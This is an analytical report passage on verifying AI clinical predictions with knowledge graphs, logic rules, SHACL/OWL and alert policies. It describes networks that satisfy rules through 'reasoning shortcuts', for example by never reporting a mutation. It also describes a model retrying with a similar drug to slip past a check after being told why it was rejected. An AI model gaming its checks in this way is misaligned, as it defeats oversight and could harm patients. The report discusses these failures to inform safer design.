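Suppose a program splits the text, links the terms, reads the values and negations, and assigns the dates, and that each of these four steps is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the share of claims that come through all four steps correctly is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.815

Nearly one claim in five contains a mistake. Mistakes are more likely when a rule needs several facts, as the nivolumab rule with its exception does. With four facts there are sixteen chances to go wrong, and the program gets all sixteen right only 44% of the time (0.95 to the power of 16).

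Errors in the four steps are unlikely to be independent, because a hurried sentence full of abbreviations is harder to split, link and date. If each step stays 95% accurate overall, the share of claims that come through all four correctly ranges from 80%, if the errors never fall on the same claims, to 95%, if they always do. But a step tested on clean input may do worse when it receives an earlier mistake. *Tracing the Cascade* (Feng, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports this in AI agents answering questions about proteins, where later steps carried forward and amplified an early false premise. Measuring the whole translation on real notes is therefore better than multiplying the accuracies of its steps.

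Some linking mistakes are harmless. If the program links "amoxicillin" to a particular amoxicillin capsule, the allergy rule still applies, provided the graph lists the capsule as a penicillin. But the warning may never appear if the program links the word to a different antibiotic.

### Checking against the patient's own record

Once a prediction and a patient's record are in the same form, a program can also compare them directly. The result can disagree with a check against general medical knowledge. Suppose a language model correctly writes in a discharge summary that a patient with a penicillin allergy received amoxicillin. The record supports the sentence, but a check against medical knowledge flags the treatment. Conversely, "the patient has diabetes and takes metformin" would pass a check against medical knowledge but may be false of this patient.

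Chung and colleagues' system, VeriFact, checks summaries against the patient's other notes. A language model retrieves relevant facts and labels each statement "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed". On 13,290 statements about 100 patients, its labels matched a consensus of clinicians up to 92.7% of the time, while the clinicians agreed with one another at most 88.5% of the time. On statements that at least one clinician had labeled "not supported", they agreed only 31–34% of the time. Selecting disputed cases lowers that figure, but it still suggests that the clinicians' consensus is unreliable on the errors such a system is meant to find.

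*CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) builds a separate graph for each patient from diagnoses, medicines, test results and other records. For each sentence in a discharge summary, the program retrieves related items from the graph, and a language model grades the evidence. E1 means direct support, E2 indirect support (such as long-term metformin use for a claim of diabetes), E3 no support, and E4 contradiction.

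The quality of the translation greatly affected how well the system detected errors. With the original instructions, the program turned one patient's record into 240 items, including three separate items for the patient. Better instructions reduced the total to 58. The system's F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right, rose from 0.55 to 0.79.

Ye and colleagues tested the system on 1,103 sentences about 50 patients, after a language model had planted errors such as changing pneumonia to tuberculosis. The best version detected 90.9% of the planted contradictions, and 76.5% of its contradiction flags were correct. Scores for individual types of error were much lower, with an F1 score of 0.15 for reversed negations and 0.11 for invented facts, probably because the system had to identify the type of error as well as detect it.

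Invented facts may be the most common problem in practice. In a test on 25 summaries written by Meditron-7B, a medical language model, 38 of the system's 45 flags were for invented facts. No doctor confirmed the flags, and some may have resulted from gaps in the record. In another case, the system flagged a true statement that a patient had received intravenous fluids, because the procedure records didn't mention them. The patient graphs contain no general rules about drug interactions or contraindications, so the system can confirm that a patient received a drug without flagging that it was dangerous.

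Zeba and colleagues check summaries without a generative language model. Their program pairs each claim in a summary with the most similar claim in the record, then applies six kinds of rule. These cover negation, the order of events, numbers and units, conditions that can't occur together, facts that imply other facts, and omissions. The rule that pneumonia implies antibiotics is general medical knowledge, and it could be wrong for a viral pneumonia.

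The reported precision of 0.89 on 3,786 claims is the share of "supported" verdicts that were right. A clinician who has to deal with the warnings needs to know how many of those are wrong. The published results imply that the program flagged 656 of the 944 claims that lacked support, or 69%. It also flagged 502 claims that the record did support, so 43% of its warnings were wrong. Clinicians had reviewed the extracted claims beforehand, and the program might do worse without that review.

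The program also labels a claim "not supported" whether the record contradicts it or never mentions it. VeriFact has a separate label, "not addressed", for claims the record never mentions, but applying it consistently is difficult. In an example from Chung and colleagues, VeriFact labelled a history of heart muscle disease "not supported" and vomiting "not addressed", although its explanation for both labels was that the retrieved notes did not mention the condition.

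## Running the check: what support, contradiction and silence prove

Once the prediction and the patient's record are in the graph's terms, the verdict is a matter of logic. Let K stand for the graph with its rules and constraints, P for the facts about the patient, and h for the prediction. K and P together *imply* h if h is true in every possible situation in which everything in K and P is true. The three verdicts are then:

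- **Supported:** K and P imply h.
- **Contradicted:** K and P imply not-h.
- **Silent:** K and P imply neither.

In the amoxicillin example, K contains the drug's class and the allergy rule, P contains the patient's allergy, and h is "this patient should receive amoxicillin". K, P and h cannot all be true.

A reasoning program (a reasoner) can't go through every possible situation, so many reasoners add h to K and P and look for a clash, such as the same drug being both suitable and unsuitable for the same patient. If there is a clash, K and P imply not-h. To test for support, the reasoner adds not-h instead of h and looks for a clash.

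### The guarantee and its conditions

Suppose the reasoner returns "contradicted". If the reasoner is sound, meaning that it derives only what follows from its premises, then K and P imply not-h. If everything in K and P is also true, then h is false. And if the translation program turned the model's output into h correctly, the model's prediction is false too.

This guarantee holds only if the reasoner is sound, K and P are true, and the translation is correct. If a nurse recorded an upset stomach as a penicillin allergy, P is false and the amoxicillin may be fine. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) attaches similar conditions to every guarantee of this kind, which covers what the user wanted only if the formal rules capture the requirement and the symbols keep their intended meaning.

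Only the statements used in the derivation have to be true, so the conditions are a little easier to meet than they look. A graph with four million relations certainly contains errors, but the case against amoxicillin uses one triple, one rule and one allergy entry, all of which a clinician can check.

By the same argument, a supported prediction is true under the same conditions. This is less useful, because a hospital that can derive the answer from the graph and the record hardly needs a model to predict it.

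Soundness also doesn't ensure that the reasoner finds every contradiction, a property called completeness. Marra and colleagues note that exact reasoning can take a lot of computation, so some systems approximate it or stop it early. A reasoner that stops at a time limit may still be sound, but when it returns "silent", it may have missed a contradiction that it would have found with more time.

### What silence leaves open

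If the verdict is silent, h is true in at least one situation that fits K and P and false in at least one other. For example, if the graph covers only antibiotics, the verdict on a prediction of gout is silent whether or not the patient has gout.

Silence can still be weak statistical evidence that a prediction is correct. In the earlier example of a model with 100 errors in 1,000 predictions, the check left 895 predictions unflagged. Of these, 40 were wrong, or 4.5%, compared with 10% of all predictions. But that improvement is an average, and the check doesn't change the error rate for kinds of predictions that the graph doesn't cover.

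Some graphs are silent about nearly everything a model might get wrong. Purohit and colleagues point out that traditional knowledge graphs hold only positive facts. Such a graph can't contradict a positive prediction, however large it is. To see why, imagine a situation in which every possible triple is true, so that every patient has every disease and should receive every drug. This is medically absurd, but it makes all the positive facts true, along with every rule that derives one positive fact from others. The prediction is a triple too, so it is also true in that situation, and K and P therefore can't imply that it is false. (They can contradict a prediction that something is absent. If the record contains viral pneumonia, the hierarchy alone contradicts "no infection".)

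K can contradict a positive prediction only if it contains a statement that rules something out, for example that two classes have no members in common. Even PrimeKG's triple "drug, contraindicated for, disease" conflicts with a proposed treatment only if someone adds the rule that patients should not receive drugs contraindicated for a disease they have. The "NoNivolumab" entry that Purohit and colleagues' program adds to some patients' records also needs such a rule. A standard reasoner treats it as just another name, so it finds no conflict when a patient has both "Nivolumab" and "NoNivolumab" as drugs.

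### When the record contradicts itself

In *Integrating and Reasoning with Data-Induced Information*, Papi describes three classifiers that predict from a patient's data whether the patient is diabetic, male or pregnant. An ontology contains the rule that pregnant patients cannot be male, but nothing prevents the classifiers from labelling the same patient as male and pregnant.

If they do, no possible situation makes K and P all true. K and P then imply every statement, because a claim about "every situation in which K and P are true" has no exceptions when no such situation exists. For example, they imply both that the patient should receive amoxicillin and that the patient should not. A program that tests for support first would approve every prediction about this patient, and one that tests for contradiction first would reject them all.

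A check should therefore test K and P for consistency before evaluating the prediction, and report any clash as a problem with the record or the graph. If it has to continue despite a clash, it can set aside the least data needed to remove it. Papi compares two ways of doing this when more than one choice of data would work. Suppose the classifiers label two patients as compatible blood donors but also as having incompatible blood types, which the ontology forbids. Setting aside either patient removes the clash. A third patient can donate to both.

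The "skeptical" method keeps any conclusion that holds whichever patient the program sets aside, so it still yields the conclusion that the third patient can donate to somebody. The "when in doubt, throw it out" method removes both patients and loses that conclusion. A check that used this second method would be silent more often, but Papi shows that the skeptical method takes more computation in the worst case. So far, Papi has run only preliminary experiments, which suggest that the second method is practical for datasets of moderate size.

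### Three patients and one constraint

The difference between an unknown fact and a false one is easiest to see with the nivolumab rule. Its simple version, without the exception for patients who have had other treatments, is that no patient with an EGFR mutation should receive nivolumab. A model proposes the drug for three patients with lung cancer. One tested positive for the mutation, one tested negative, and one was never tested.

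| Patient | Open-world reading | Closed-world check with the ban only | Closed-world check with the ban and a required test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested positive | Contradicted | Fails | Fails because of the mutation |
| Tested negative | Silent | Passes | Passes |
| Never tested | Silent | Passes | Fails because there is no result |

On an open-world reading, the rule contradicts the proposal for the patient who tested positive. It is silent about the other two, since a rule about when not to give nivolumab can't show that anyone should have it.

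A closed-world check works from what is in the data. In the formal definitions that Purohit and colleagues give for their constraints, a condition has the value 1 if a patient meets it and 0 if not, and the value of "not" is one minus the value of the condition. Let m be the condition "the record links this patient to an EGFR mutation". Anyone proposed for nivolumab must satisfy "not m":

- Tested positive: m = 1, so not m = 1 − 1 = 0, and the patient fails.
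- Tested negative: m = 0, so not m = 1 − 0 = 1, and the patient passes.
- Never tested: m = 0, so not m = 1 − 0 = 1, and the patient passes.

The calculation is the same for the untested patient as for the patient who tested negative, because neither record contains a link to the mutation. This is easy to overlook in Purohit and colleagues' own illustration, where the patient who fails has a link to EGFR and the patient who passes has no biomarker entry at all. They describe the second patient as "not EGFR-mutated", but an untested patient would look the same in the diagram. They also state that a missing fact in their graph should count as unknown, whereas the ban treats it as false.

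A second constraint fixes this by requiring anyone proposed for nivolumab to have at least one EGFR test result. The three patients have 1, 1 and 0 results, so only the untested patient violates it. Patients must satisfy both constraints, so each patient's combined value is the smaller of the two constraint values, which gives 0, 1 and 0.

The program now flags two patients for different reasons. It has evidence against the first proposal. For the untested patient, it has found only that the patient needs a test, and nivolumab may turn out to be a reasonable choice. If the screen shows "failed" for both, a clinician could conclude that the untested patient has the mutation.

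If the second constraint required exactly one result, it would flag a patient whose doctors repeated the test after the cancer progressed. If it accepted any result, an entry such as "not enough tissue" would satisfy it, so it should list the results that count.

### SHACL and OWL

SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, is the usual language for closed-world checks of this kind. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains it. A developer writes a "shape", which is a set of constraints and a description of the items they apply to. A program then tests each of those items and reports any failures.

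The current SHACL standard dates from July 2017. A revision is under way, but W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026) was still a working draft on 28 August 2026. Nicholas Car wrote to another W3C group that the working group planned to apply in January for the next stage, Candidate Recommendation. A companion document, announced in W3C's *First Public Working Draft*, would add rules that derive new triples. For now, the 2017 version is the better choice for a hospital that needs a stable standard.

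SHACL has two features that can make a report look better than it should. The first is that a shape applies only to its targets. If a shape targets everything with the type "Patient" and an import program fails to give some records that type, the SHACL program never tests those records, so the report contains no failures for them.

The second is that a SHACL program doesn't have to derive new facts before it tests the data. It does recognise a member of a subclass as a member of the class above. But suppose a record says "exon 19 deletion", a common EGFR mutation, and a separate rule is needed to derive that the patient is EGFR-positive. Unless some program applies that rule first, the check finds no violation of the ban. Under the W3C standard, whoever writes a set of shapes can declare which kind of inference it needs, and a program that doesn't support that kind must then report a failure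 instead of carrying on without it.

OWL, the Web Ontology Language, is for deriving facts and uses the open-world reading. A developer can write the same two statements in OWL: nobody with an EGFR mutation is a candidate for nivolumab, and every candidate has an EGFR test result. The reasoner again finds a clash for the patient who tested positive. It finds no clash for the untested patient, and derives from the second statement that this patient has a test result the graph doesn't list.

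Storing the model's proposal in the graph as a fact has a worse consequence. The reasoner combines "this patient is a candidate for nivolumab" with the ban and derives that the patient has no EGFR mutation. The inference is valid, but it turns a model's suggestion into a negative genetic finding for a patient nobody tested. The program should keep each prediction separate from the patient's facts, add it only for the check, and then remove it along with everything derived from it.

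OWL and SHACL work well together if the OWL reasoner first derives what follows from the record and the SHACL program then checks the result for prohibited and missing entries. However, a SHACL failure may come from a gap in the record rather than a logical contradiction. For example, the record may omit an earlier treatment that would have triggered an exception to a ban.

### Rules that can be partly true

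Facts that a program extracts from clinical notes are often uncertain, and some developers build that uncertainty into the rules. A logic tensor network gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and replaces "and", "not" and "if-then" with arithmetic on those degrees. A small change in a degree changes the result only slightly, which lets developers train a neural network to satisfy the rules as far as possible.

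Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable multimodal AI and neuro-symbolic clinical decision support system*, used such a network in a system for age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in older people. A language model extracts facts from a clinic's documents, and the system checks them against 37 constraints on documentation and billing, not on diagnosis or the choice of treatment. One constraint requires the diagnosis and the injection to be for the same eye. In an example where the eyes match, the constraint has a truth value of 0.98 and the record passes. When the diagnosis is for the right eye and the injection for the left, the value is 0.12 and the system rejects the claim until someone corrects it.

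Wang and colleagues call this validation layer "deterministic" but describe its rules as "soft constraints". Both can be accurate, since the layer may always return the same verdict for the same degrees of truth. But a reader could easily take "deterministic" to mean that a record must satisfy every rule to pass. Wang and colleagues mention thresholds without giving a value, so it is unclear what would happen to a record that scored 0.6.

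They also write the rule about eyes in two ways. The first version requires the diagnosis and the procedure to have the same side recorded. The second requires that if the diagnosis has a side, the procedure has the same one. Both catch a mismatch, but in ordinary logic a record that gives no side for the diagnosis automatically satisfies the second version, just as the untested patient satisfied the ban on nivolumab.

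The system processed 24 documents about one patient and flagged problems in eight of them. After corrections, all the claims met the coding requirements. The results show that the system can run from start to finish. They don't show how often its soft rules would miss an error, because the team had refined the rules and thresholds partly on the same documents.

A threshold could let errors through. Suppose the program gives "this patient has an EGFR mutation" a truth value of 0.3, and the model definitely proposes nivolumab. Under the usual definitions, the truth value of the ban is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, the proposal passes, although the program found some evidence of the mutation. Averaging can hide even a definite breach. If a system averaged 37 constraints, a record that fully satisfied 36 and completely broke the other would score 36 ÷ 37 = 0.97.

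The choice of formula matters as well. Let a be the truth value of the "if" part of a rule and b that of the "then" part. When both are 0.5, three common definitions of "if a then b" give three different answers:

| Definition | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | the smaller of 1 and 1 − a + b | 1 |
| Reichenbach | 1 − a + ab | 0.75 |
| Kleene–Dienes | the larger of 1 − a and b | 0.5 |

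If every value is exactly 0 or 1, all three formulas agree with ordinary logic, and the guarantee still holds, provided that breaking any one rule is enough to fail the check. With values in between, the guarantee is much weaker. Under the Łukasiewicz definition, for example, a fully true rule ensures only that the "then" part has at least as high a value as the "if" part. This compares two numbers in the program and doesn't necessarily give a clinician any information about the patient.

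A weaker guarantee is available if the numbers are accurate probabilities. If the ban is certainly correct and there is a 70% probability that the patient has the mutation, the probability that the proposal is wrong is at least 70%. If a rule needs two facts, each with a probability of 90%, the probability that both are true is at least 80%, because each has a 10% chance of being false and the chance that either is false is therefore at most 20%. Marra and colleagues recommend probability bounds as one alternative where a full guarantee isn't feasible. They also warn that a network's outputs may not behave like probabilities. For example, if two independent events have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, the probability of both is 0.14, but a network trained to combine the two numbers can learn a different formula that still gives results between 0 and 1.

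A hospital can also keep uncertainty out of the rules by having the program apply strict rules only to facts it extracted with high confidence and ask a person about the rest. The guarantee then depends on the extracted facts being true, and people can measure how often they are by comparing them with the notes.

### Satisfying the rules with the wrong concepts

A system can also follow strict rules perfectly while misreading the facts they refer to, which can happen when developers train a neural network together with the rules. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies systems in which a network picks out concepts from an input, such as an image, and fixed rules derive a label from those concepts. The training data usually contain the correct labels but not the correct concepts. A reasoning shortcut occurs when the network does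 as well as possible on the labels while using concepts that don't mean what the developers intended.

Their example is a self-driving car with the rule that it must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. The car's network can learn to classify pedestrians as red lights, and the car will still stop every time. If developers then reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to drive through red lights in an emergency, the ambulance might not stop for pedestrians.

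The same thing could happen with the X-ray rule from the start of this report. Suppose a patient has a pleural effusion exactly when the image shows both an enlarged heart and an obscured diaphragm, and the training data label only the diagnosis. A network could mistake each sign for the other and still get every diagnosis right. But another rule that used only the enlarged heart, perhaps to suggest heart failure, would give wrong answers, and an explanation would point the clinician to the wrong part of the image.

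Marconato and colleagues prove a formula for the number of ways this can happen. Let g be the true concepts in an image, α(g) the concepts the network reports, and β the rule that turns concepts into a label. In an idealised setting, the number of solutions that get every training label right is the number of functions α for which

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

The two signs in the X-ray rule have four possible combinations. When both are present, the network has to report both. For each of the other three combinations, it can report any of the three that lead to "no effusion". That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 solutions, of which only one has the right concepts every time and the other 26 are shortcuts.

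More data of the same kind can't exclude these shortcuts, because this count already assumes that every combination occurs in training. Marconato and colleagues confirmed this with a task in which the label depends on whether the number of true concepts is odd or even. They trained three kinds of system, including logic tensor networks, on every possible combination and kept 30 runs of each kind that predicted the labels almost perfectly. All 90 had learned a shortcut, but none did when the researchers changed the design so that the network had to read each concept separately.

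That change was not enough when the training data had gaps. In a task of adding two handwritten digits, the researchers trained the systems on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. The logic tensor network had an F1 score of 98.1 out of 100 for the sums but 0.3 for the digits. Its digit score rose to 98.6 when the researchers labelled some of the digits and also penalised the network for using some digits much more than others. Neither step alone worked as well for this network.

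Strictly enforcing the rules doesn't solve the problem either. Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog, a system whose outputs are guaranteed to follow the rules, on real driving scenes with 21 concepts. It scored 71.4 for the driving decisions and 39.4 for the concepts. Also training it on labelled concepts raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the decision score to 68.2.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, examine whether developers can rule out shortcuts in advance. In their example, a network has four outputs that should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The constraints state that the first and last outputs add up to 3, as do the middle two. Even if each digit can be used only once, eight assignments satisfy both constraints. Fixing the second output as 1 leaves two. (The paper says four, but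 the third output must then be 2, so only 0 and 3 remain to be placed.) Takemura and colleagues provide a program that searches for such alternatives and another that adds constraints until only the intended assignment remains. They also prove that the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set of constraints.

Some shortcuts are much cruder. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes how a network can satisfy "if P, then Q" by never reporting P. A network trained mainly to satisfy the ban on nivolumab could learn never to report an EGFR mutation, and every patient would then pass.

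*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) concludes that many tasks don't contain enough information for a network to learn the right concepts. The network should then be uncertain which interpretation is correct. But many systems treat the concepts as independent of one another to simplify the calculations. According to *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026), this leads the network to choose one interpretation without evidence for preferring it. High confidence in a concept therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut.

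A hospital that buys a finished model and checks its predictions afterwards avoids the problem as long as nobody trained the model on those rules and the patient's facts come from a source other than the model. The risk returns if the facts come from a network trained on the rules, or if a developer uses the check's results to retrain the model. The number of contradictions may then fall without the predictions getting better. To find out, clinicians need to label the concepts themselves, such as whether each X-ray shows an enlarged heart, in a sample of cases and compare those labels with the network's output.

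## Deciding what happens when a prediction fails the check

When the check contradicts a prediction, the hospital's software can show the prediction with a warning, withhold it, ask the model for another answer, or pass the case to a person. The best choice depends on how often the check is right in such cases, and on how much harm would come from letting a wrong prediction through or blocking a correct one.

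### What each response costs

A warning leaves the decision with the doctor. If a language model proposes amoxicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy, the doctor may see the warning, know that the "allergy" was an upset stomach, and prescribe the drug anyway. But a doctor can dismiss a correct warning just as easily, especially after seeing many wrong ones that day.

Blocking a prediction that fails the check works even when the doctor is in a hurry. But a mistake in the graph or the patient's record can then keep a patient from getting a treatment, so blocking suits rules that have few exceptions and prevent serious harm. Someone still needs the authority to lift the block.

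Asking the model again takes none of the clinician's time and may correct a slip, such as a dose in the wrong unit, but each new attempt could also produce a wrong answer that passes the check.

If the software abstains, it shows the clinician a notice that there is no prediction for this patient, and the clinician decides as they would have without the model. But some groups of patients will go without predictions more often than others. For example, if a rule about asthma contradicts many of a model's pneumonia predictions, patients with asthma lose most of whatever benefit the model brings.

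Passing the case to a pharmacist or a second doctor takes the most staff time, but that person can ask the patient for information missing from both the graph and the record.

Developers can combine these responses. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains (extended preprint)*, describe a program that helps assessors write damage reports on medical devices. Before a language model writes a section, a reasoner tests whether the input contains enough information. The program stops if a mandatory item is missing, but it can issue only a warning when there are too many lesser mismatches. A mandatory condition can also be met in more than one way. For the account of the damage, the program accepts either the device's type, serial number and category, or its category, a description of the damage and the party involved, so it can continue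 without a serial number.

*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* shows how much the response to a failed check matters. A specialty hospital sorted its prescription alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 3,321 of 3,427 prescriptions (96.9%), warnings stopped 37,039 of 68,341 (54.2%), and reminders stopped 517 of 52,146 (1.0%). Doctors therefore had to read or close about 100 reminders for each prescription stopped. These figures don't show that the alerts were right, and part of the difference between levels may come from the kinds of problem the hospital assigned to each. The study recommends mandatory alerts for contraindications, warnings for doses and frequencies, and reminders for low-risk matters.

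When several warnings apply to one patient, the software also has to put them in order. VerClin, a system that Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints*, ranks guidelines by adding two numbers:

position = 1 + priority + strength of match

Priority runs from 0 (critical) to 3 (low), and strength of match runs from 0 (strong) to 2 (weak). Guidelines with the lowest totals appear first. A critical guideline that matches the patient weakly gets 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, the same as a medium-priority guideline with a strong match. Fan and colleagues explain the purpose using the example of a man with chest tightness, a normal first blood test for heart damage, a sore calf and a recent 13-hour flight. A clot in the lung may be unlikely, but it is dangerous enough that the guideline about it should not be at the bottom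 of the screen.

### How many contradictions are right

Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions, and the graph has relevant information on only 60% of them. Among these covered predictions, the check contradicts 80% of the wrong ones and 3% of the correct ones, and returns nothing for the rest. The table shows the results for models that are wrong 5% and 1% of the time.

| | 5% wrong | 1% wrong |
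|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 500 | 100 |
| Wrong predictions the graph covers | 300 | 60 |
| Wrong predictions flagged | 240 | 48 |
| Correct predictions the graph covers | 5,700 | 5,940 |
| Correct predictions flagged | 171 | 178 |
| All flags | 411 | 226 |
| Share of flags that are right | 58% | 21% |
| Wrong predictions missed | 260 | 52 |

The check misses 260 errors in the first case, and 200 of them concern subjects that the graph does not cover. Better rules for the subjects already in the graph could therefore catch at most 60 more.

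When a model improves, the check has fewer errors to catch but wrongly flags about as many correct predictions. As in the earlier example with 1,000 predictions, most flags then become false alarms unless somebody adjusts the check. To keep 58% of the flags right with the better model in that example, developers would have to cut the check's false-alarm rate from 3% to about 0.6%.

Even that assumes the check still catches 80% of the covered errors. It may catch fewer, because a better model probably no longer makes the crude mistakes that violate a definition. A hospital that upgrades its model should measure the check's catch rate again, even if the rules haven't changed.

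A hospital can use the same numbers to choose a response. With the first model, blocking every flagged prediction stops 240 wrong predictions but loses 171 correct ones, or about 0.7 correct predictions for each wrong one. With the better model, the hospital loses 3.7 correct predictions for each wrong one it stops. That may still be worthwhile for amoxicillin, because a severe allergic reaction is far worse than taking a different antibiotic, but it would not be for a cancer drug with no good substitute.

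Having a person review the flagged predictions seems efficient. Of the first model's 411 flagged predictions, 240 are wrong, so a reviewer who recognises every error finds one in fewer than two cases on average. Reviewing the 4,000 predictions outside the graph's coverage is less efficient, because only 200 of them are wrong, or one in 20. With the better model, one in 100 is wrong.

### Why doctors override drug alerts

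Hospitals have long used drug-interaction alerts, and doctors override most of them. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) cites research by Phansalkar and colleagues in which override rates ranged from 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* gives rates of up to 90% and attributes them to false positives, low clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistencies between drug databases.

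A high override rate could mean that doctors ignore good warnings or that the warnings are bad. According to the 2025 review, one large academic centre found strong evidence that its warnings were bad. Its new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, leaving about four per admission that mattered. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts, and doctors accepted the new version more readily.

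We can't tell from the override rate alone how often doctors are right. If doctors overrode 87% of the first model's 411 flags in the table, they would override 358. Only 171 of the flags are false, so at least 187 of those overrides would be mistakes. The better model has 226 flags, 178 of them false. At the same rate, doctors would override 197, and up to 90% of those overrides could be right.

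Researchers have used different kinds of evidence about each patient to judge overrides. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) explains that some earlier studies assessed the reasons doctors entered in the alert window, while others used charts to confirm whether the patient then received the drug. The 2026 study looked for earlier times the patient had received the drug that set off the alert. A patient who has taken amoxicillin since the allergy was entered, with no recorded reaction, probably tolerates it. A check could look for the same evidence before issuing a warning.

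Doctors seem to use this kind of evidence already. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers alerts about a group of common painkillers that includes ibuprofen, for patients whose genes make them slow to break down some of these drugs. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. From the paper's counts, the override rate was 60% for patients with an earlier prescription for such a painkiller and 4% for the others. Doctors may have reasoned that the patient had tolerated the drug before, but taking it for longer could still cause harm.

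The rate also differed by specialty, from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology, where these painkillers are a routine treatment. A single override rate for a whole hospital can hide differences this large.

### Blocking whatever the rules don't support

The software can go further and remove every prediction that the check doesn't support, including those it doesn't contradict. In *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested this on chest X-ray reports written by seven openly available models. Each model listed its findings, such as a blunted angle at the edge of the lung, and then its diagnoses. A language model translated the findings into facts, and a reasoner removed any diagnosis that did not follow from those facts under rules that clinicians had reviewed.

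On CheXpert, a large collection of labelled X-rays, the precision of the diagnoses (the share that were right) rose by 0.2 to 7.4 percentage points, while their recall (the share of true diagnoses that the report included) fell by 1.1 to 9.2 points. MedGemma-27B, the largest of Google's models in the test, gained only 0.2 points of precision and lost 6.0 of recall. On a second collection, the same model gained 17.8 points of precision and lost 3.3 of recall. Singh and colleagues wrote a separate set of rules for each collection, so neither result reliably indicates what another hospital would see.

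The filter's "rigorous post-hoc guarantee" is only that the diagnoses follow from the model's own findings. If the model reports a blunted angle that isn't in the image, a false diagnosis of pleural effusion passes. If it correctly diagnoses an effusion but omits the blunted angle from its findings, the filter deletes a true diagnosis, and the radiologist never learns that the model suggested it. Marking the diagnosis "not supported by the findings above" instead of deleting it would let the radiologist see it.

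### When a fact is missing

Someone must also decide what the software does when it cannot determine a fact that a rule needs. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, measured how much this decision matters in a check on a mental-health chatbot. Two trainee clinical psychologists agreed on four rules, including one that a reply to a person in crisis must include a crisis contact. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, answers fifteen questions about the conversation, and a text search checks whether the reply contains 988 or 911, the US crisis and emergency numbers. The program then lets the reply through, adds a line recommending professional help, or replaces the reply with a standard message.

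If the language model can't determine a fact, the program assumes the more cautious value, so a possible crisis counts as a crisis. On 500 prompts from a test of excessive refusal, the program left 56 replies alone, added the line to 364 and blocked 80. Lyu and colleagues calculated from the same facts that the program would have blocked 24 replies if undetermined facts had never triggered a rule. If the program had instead sent every conversation with an undetermined fact to a person, it would have sent 431 of the 500.

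The psychologists saw these drawbacks and kept the cautious policy. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge they have no evidence on whether the policy catches any crisis that another would miss, and they don't consider the system ready for users.

The share of predictions blocked rose from 6% to 16% after the rules and the wording of the questions were revised. Applying the new rules to the old answers changed only one outcome in 500, so most of the increase came from the rewording, which left the language model undecided more often. A hospital that tests only its rules after an update would miss a change like this.

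Lyu and colleagues also gave the rules to the same language model as plain text and had it judge the replies directly. The model raised false crisis alarms on 23 of 81 messages, compared with 39 for the program, and each missed 2 of 13 real violations. But the model wrongly flagged a missing crisis contact in 55 of the 65 replies that had one. The program can't make that mistake, and developers can trace its other errors to a particular fact or rule.

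### Asking the model again

Retrying until an answer passes can defeat a fairly good check. In the table's example, 20% of the wrong answers within the graph's coverage pass. If the model makes five independent attempts and all of them are wrong, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.67

If a model tries again each time the check rejects its answer, a wrong answer may eventually pass. Suppose the check stops each wrong answer 80% of the time. If the model keeps giving wrong answers, one will pass within five attempts about two-thirds of the time. Where the graph has no coverage, the first wrong answer will pass.

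Usually some of the attempts will be right. Let p be the probability that any one attempt is right, and suppose as before that 97% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones pass. The share of passing answers that are right is then

0.97p ÷ (0.97p + 0.2(1 − p))

The chance that a passing answer is right is 83% for a question the model gets right half the time and 35% for one it gets right a tenth of the time. The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so more attempts make it more likely that some answer will pass without changing the chance that a passing answer is right.

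Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that this limit holds however much computing power a developer uses. They tested it on programming tasks in which a model retries until its code passes an incomplete set of tests. When they counted the harm from wrong code that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten. A medical graph is also an incomplete test, and a wrong prescription may do more harm than wrong code.

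In practice, a model's repeated attempts are seldom independent. A model that repeats the same wrong answer will fail every time, which wastes computing power but does no harm. A model that changes its answer to get past the check is more worrying, and many systems make this easier by giving the model the reason for the failure. Suppose the software rejects nivolumab, giving an EGFR mutation as the reason, and the model proposes pembrolizumab instead. The same medical objection applies, since the two drugs work in the same way. But if the graph has no rule about pembrolizumab, the check finds no conflict, and software that counts this as a pass accepts the new proposal.

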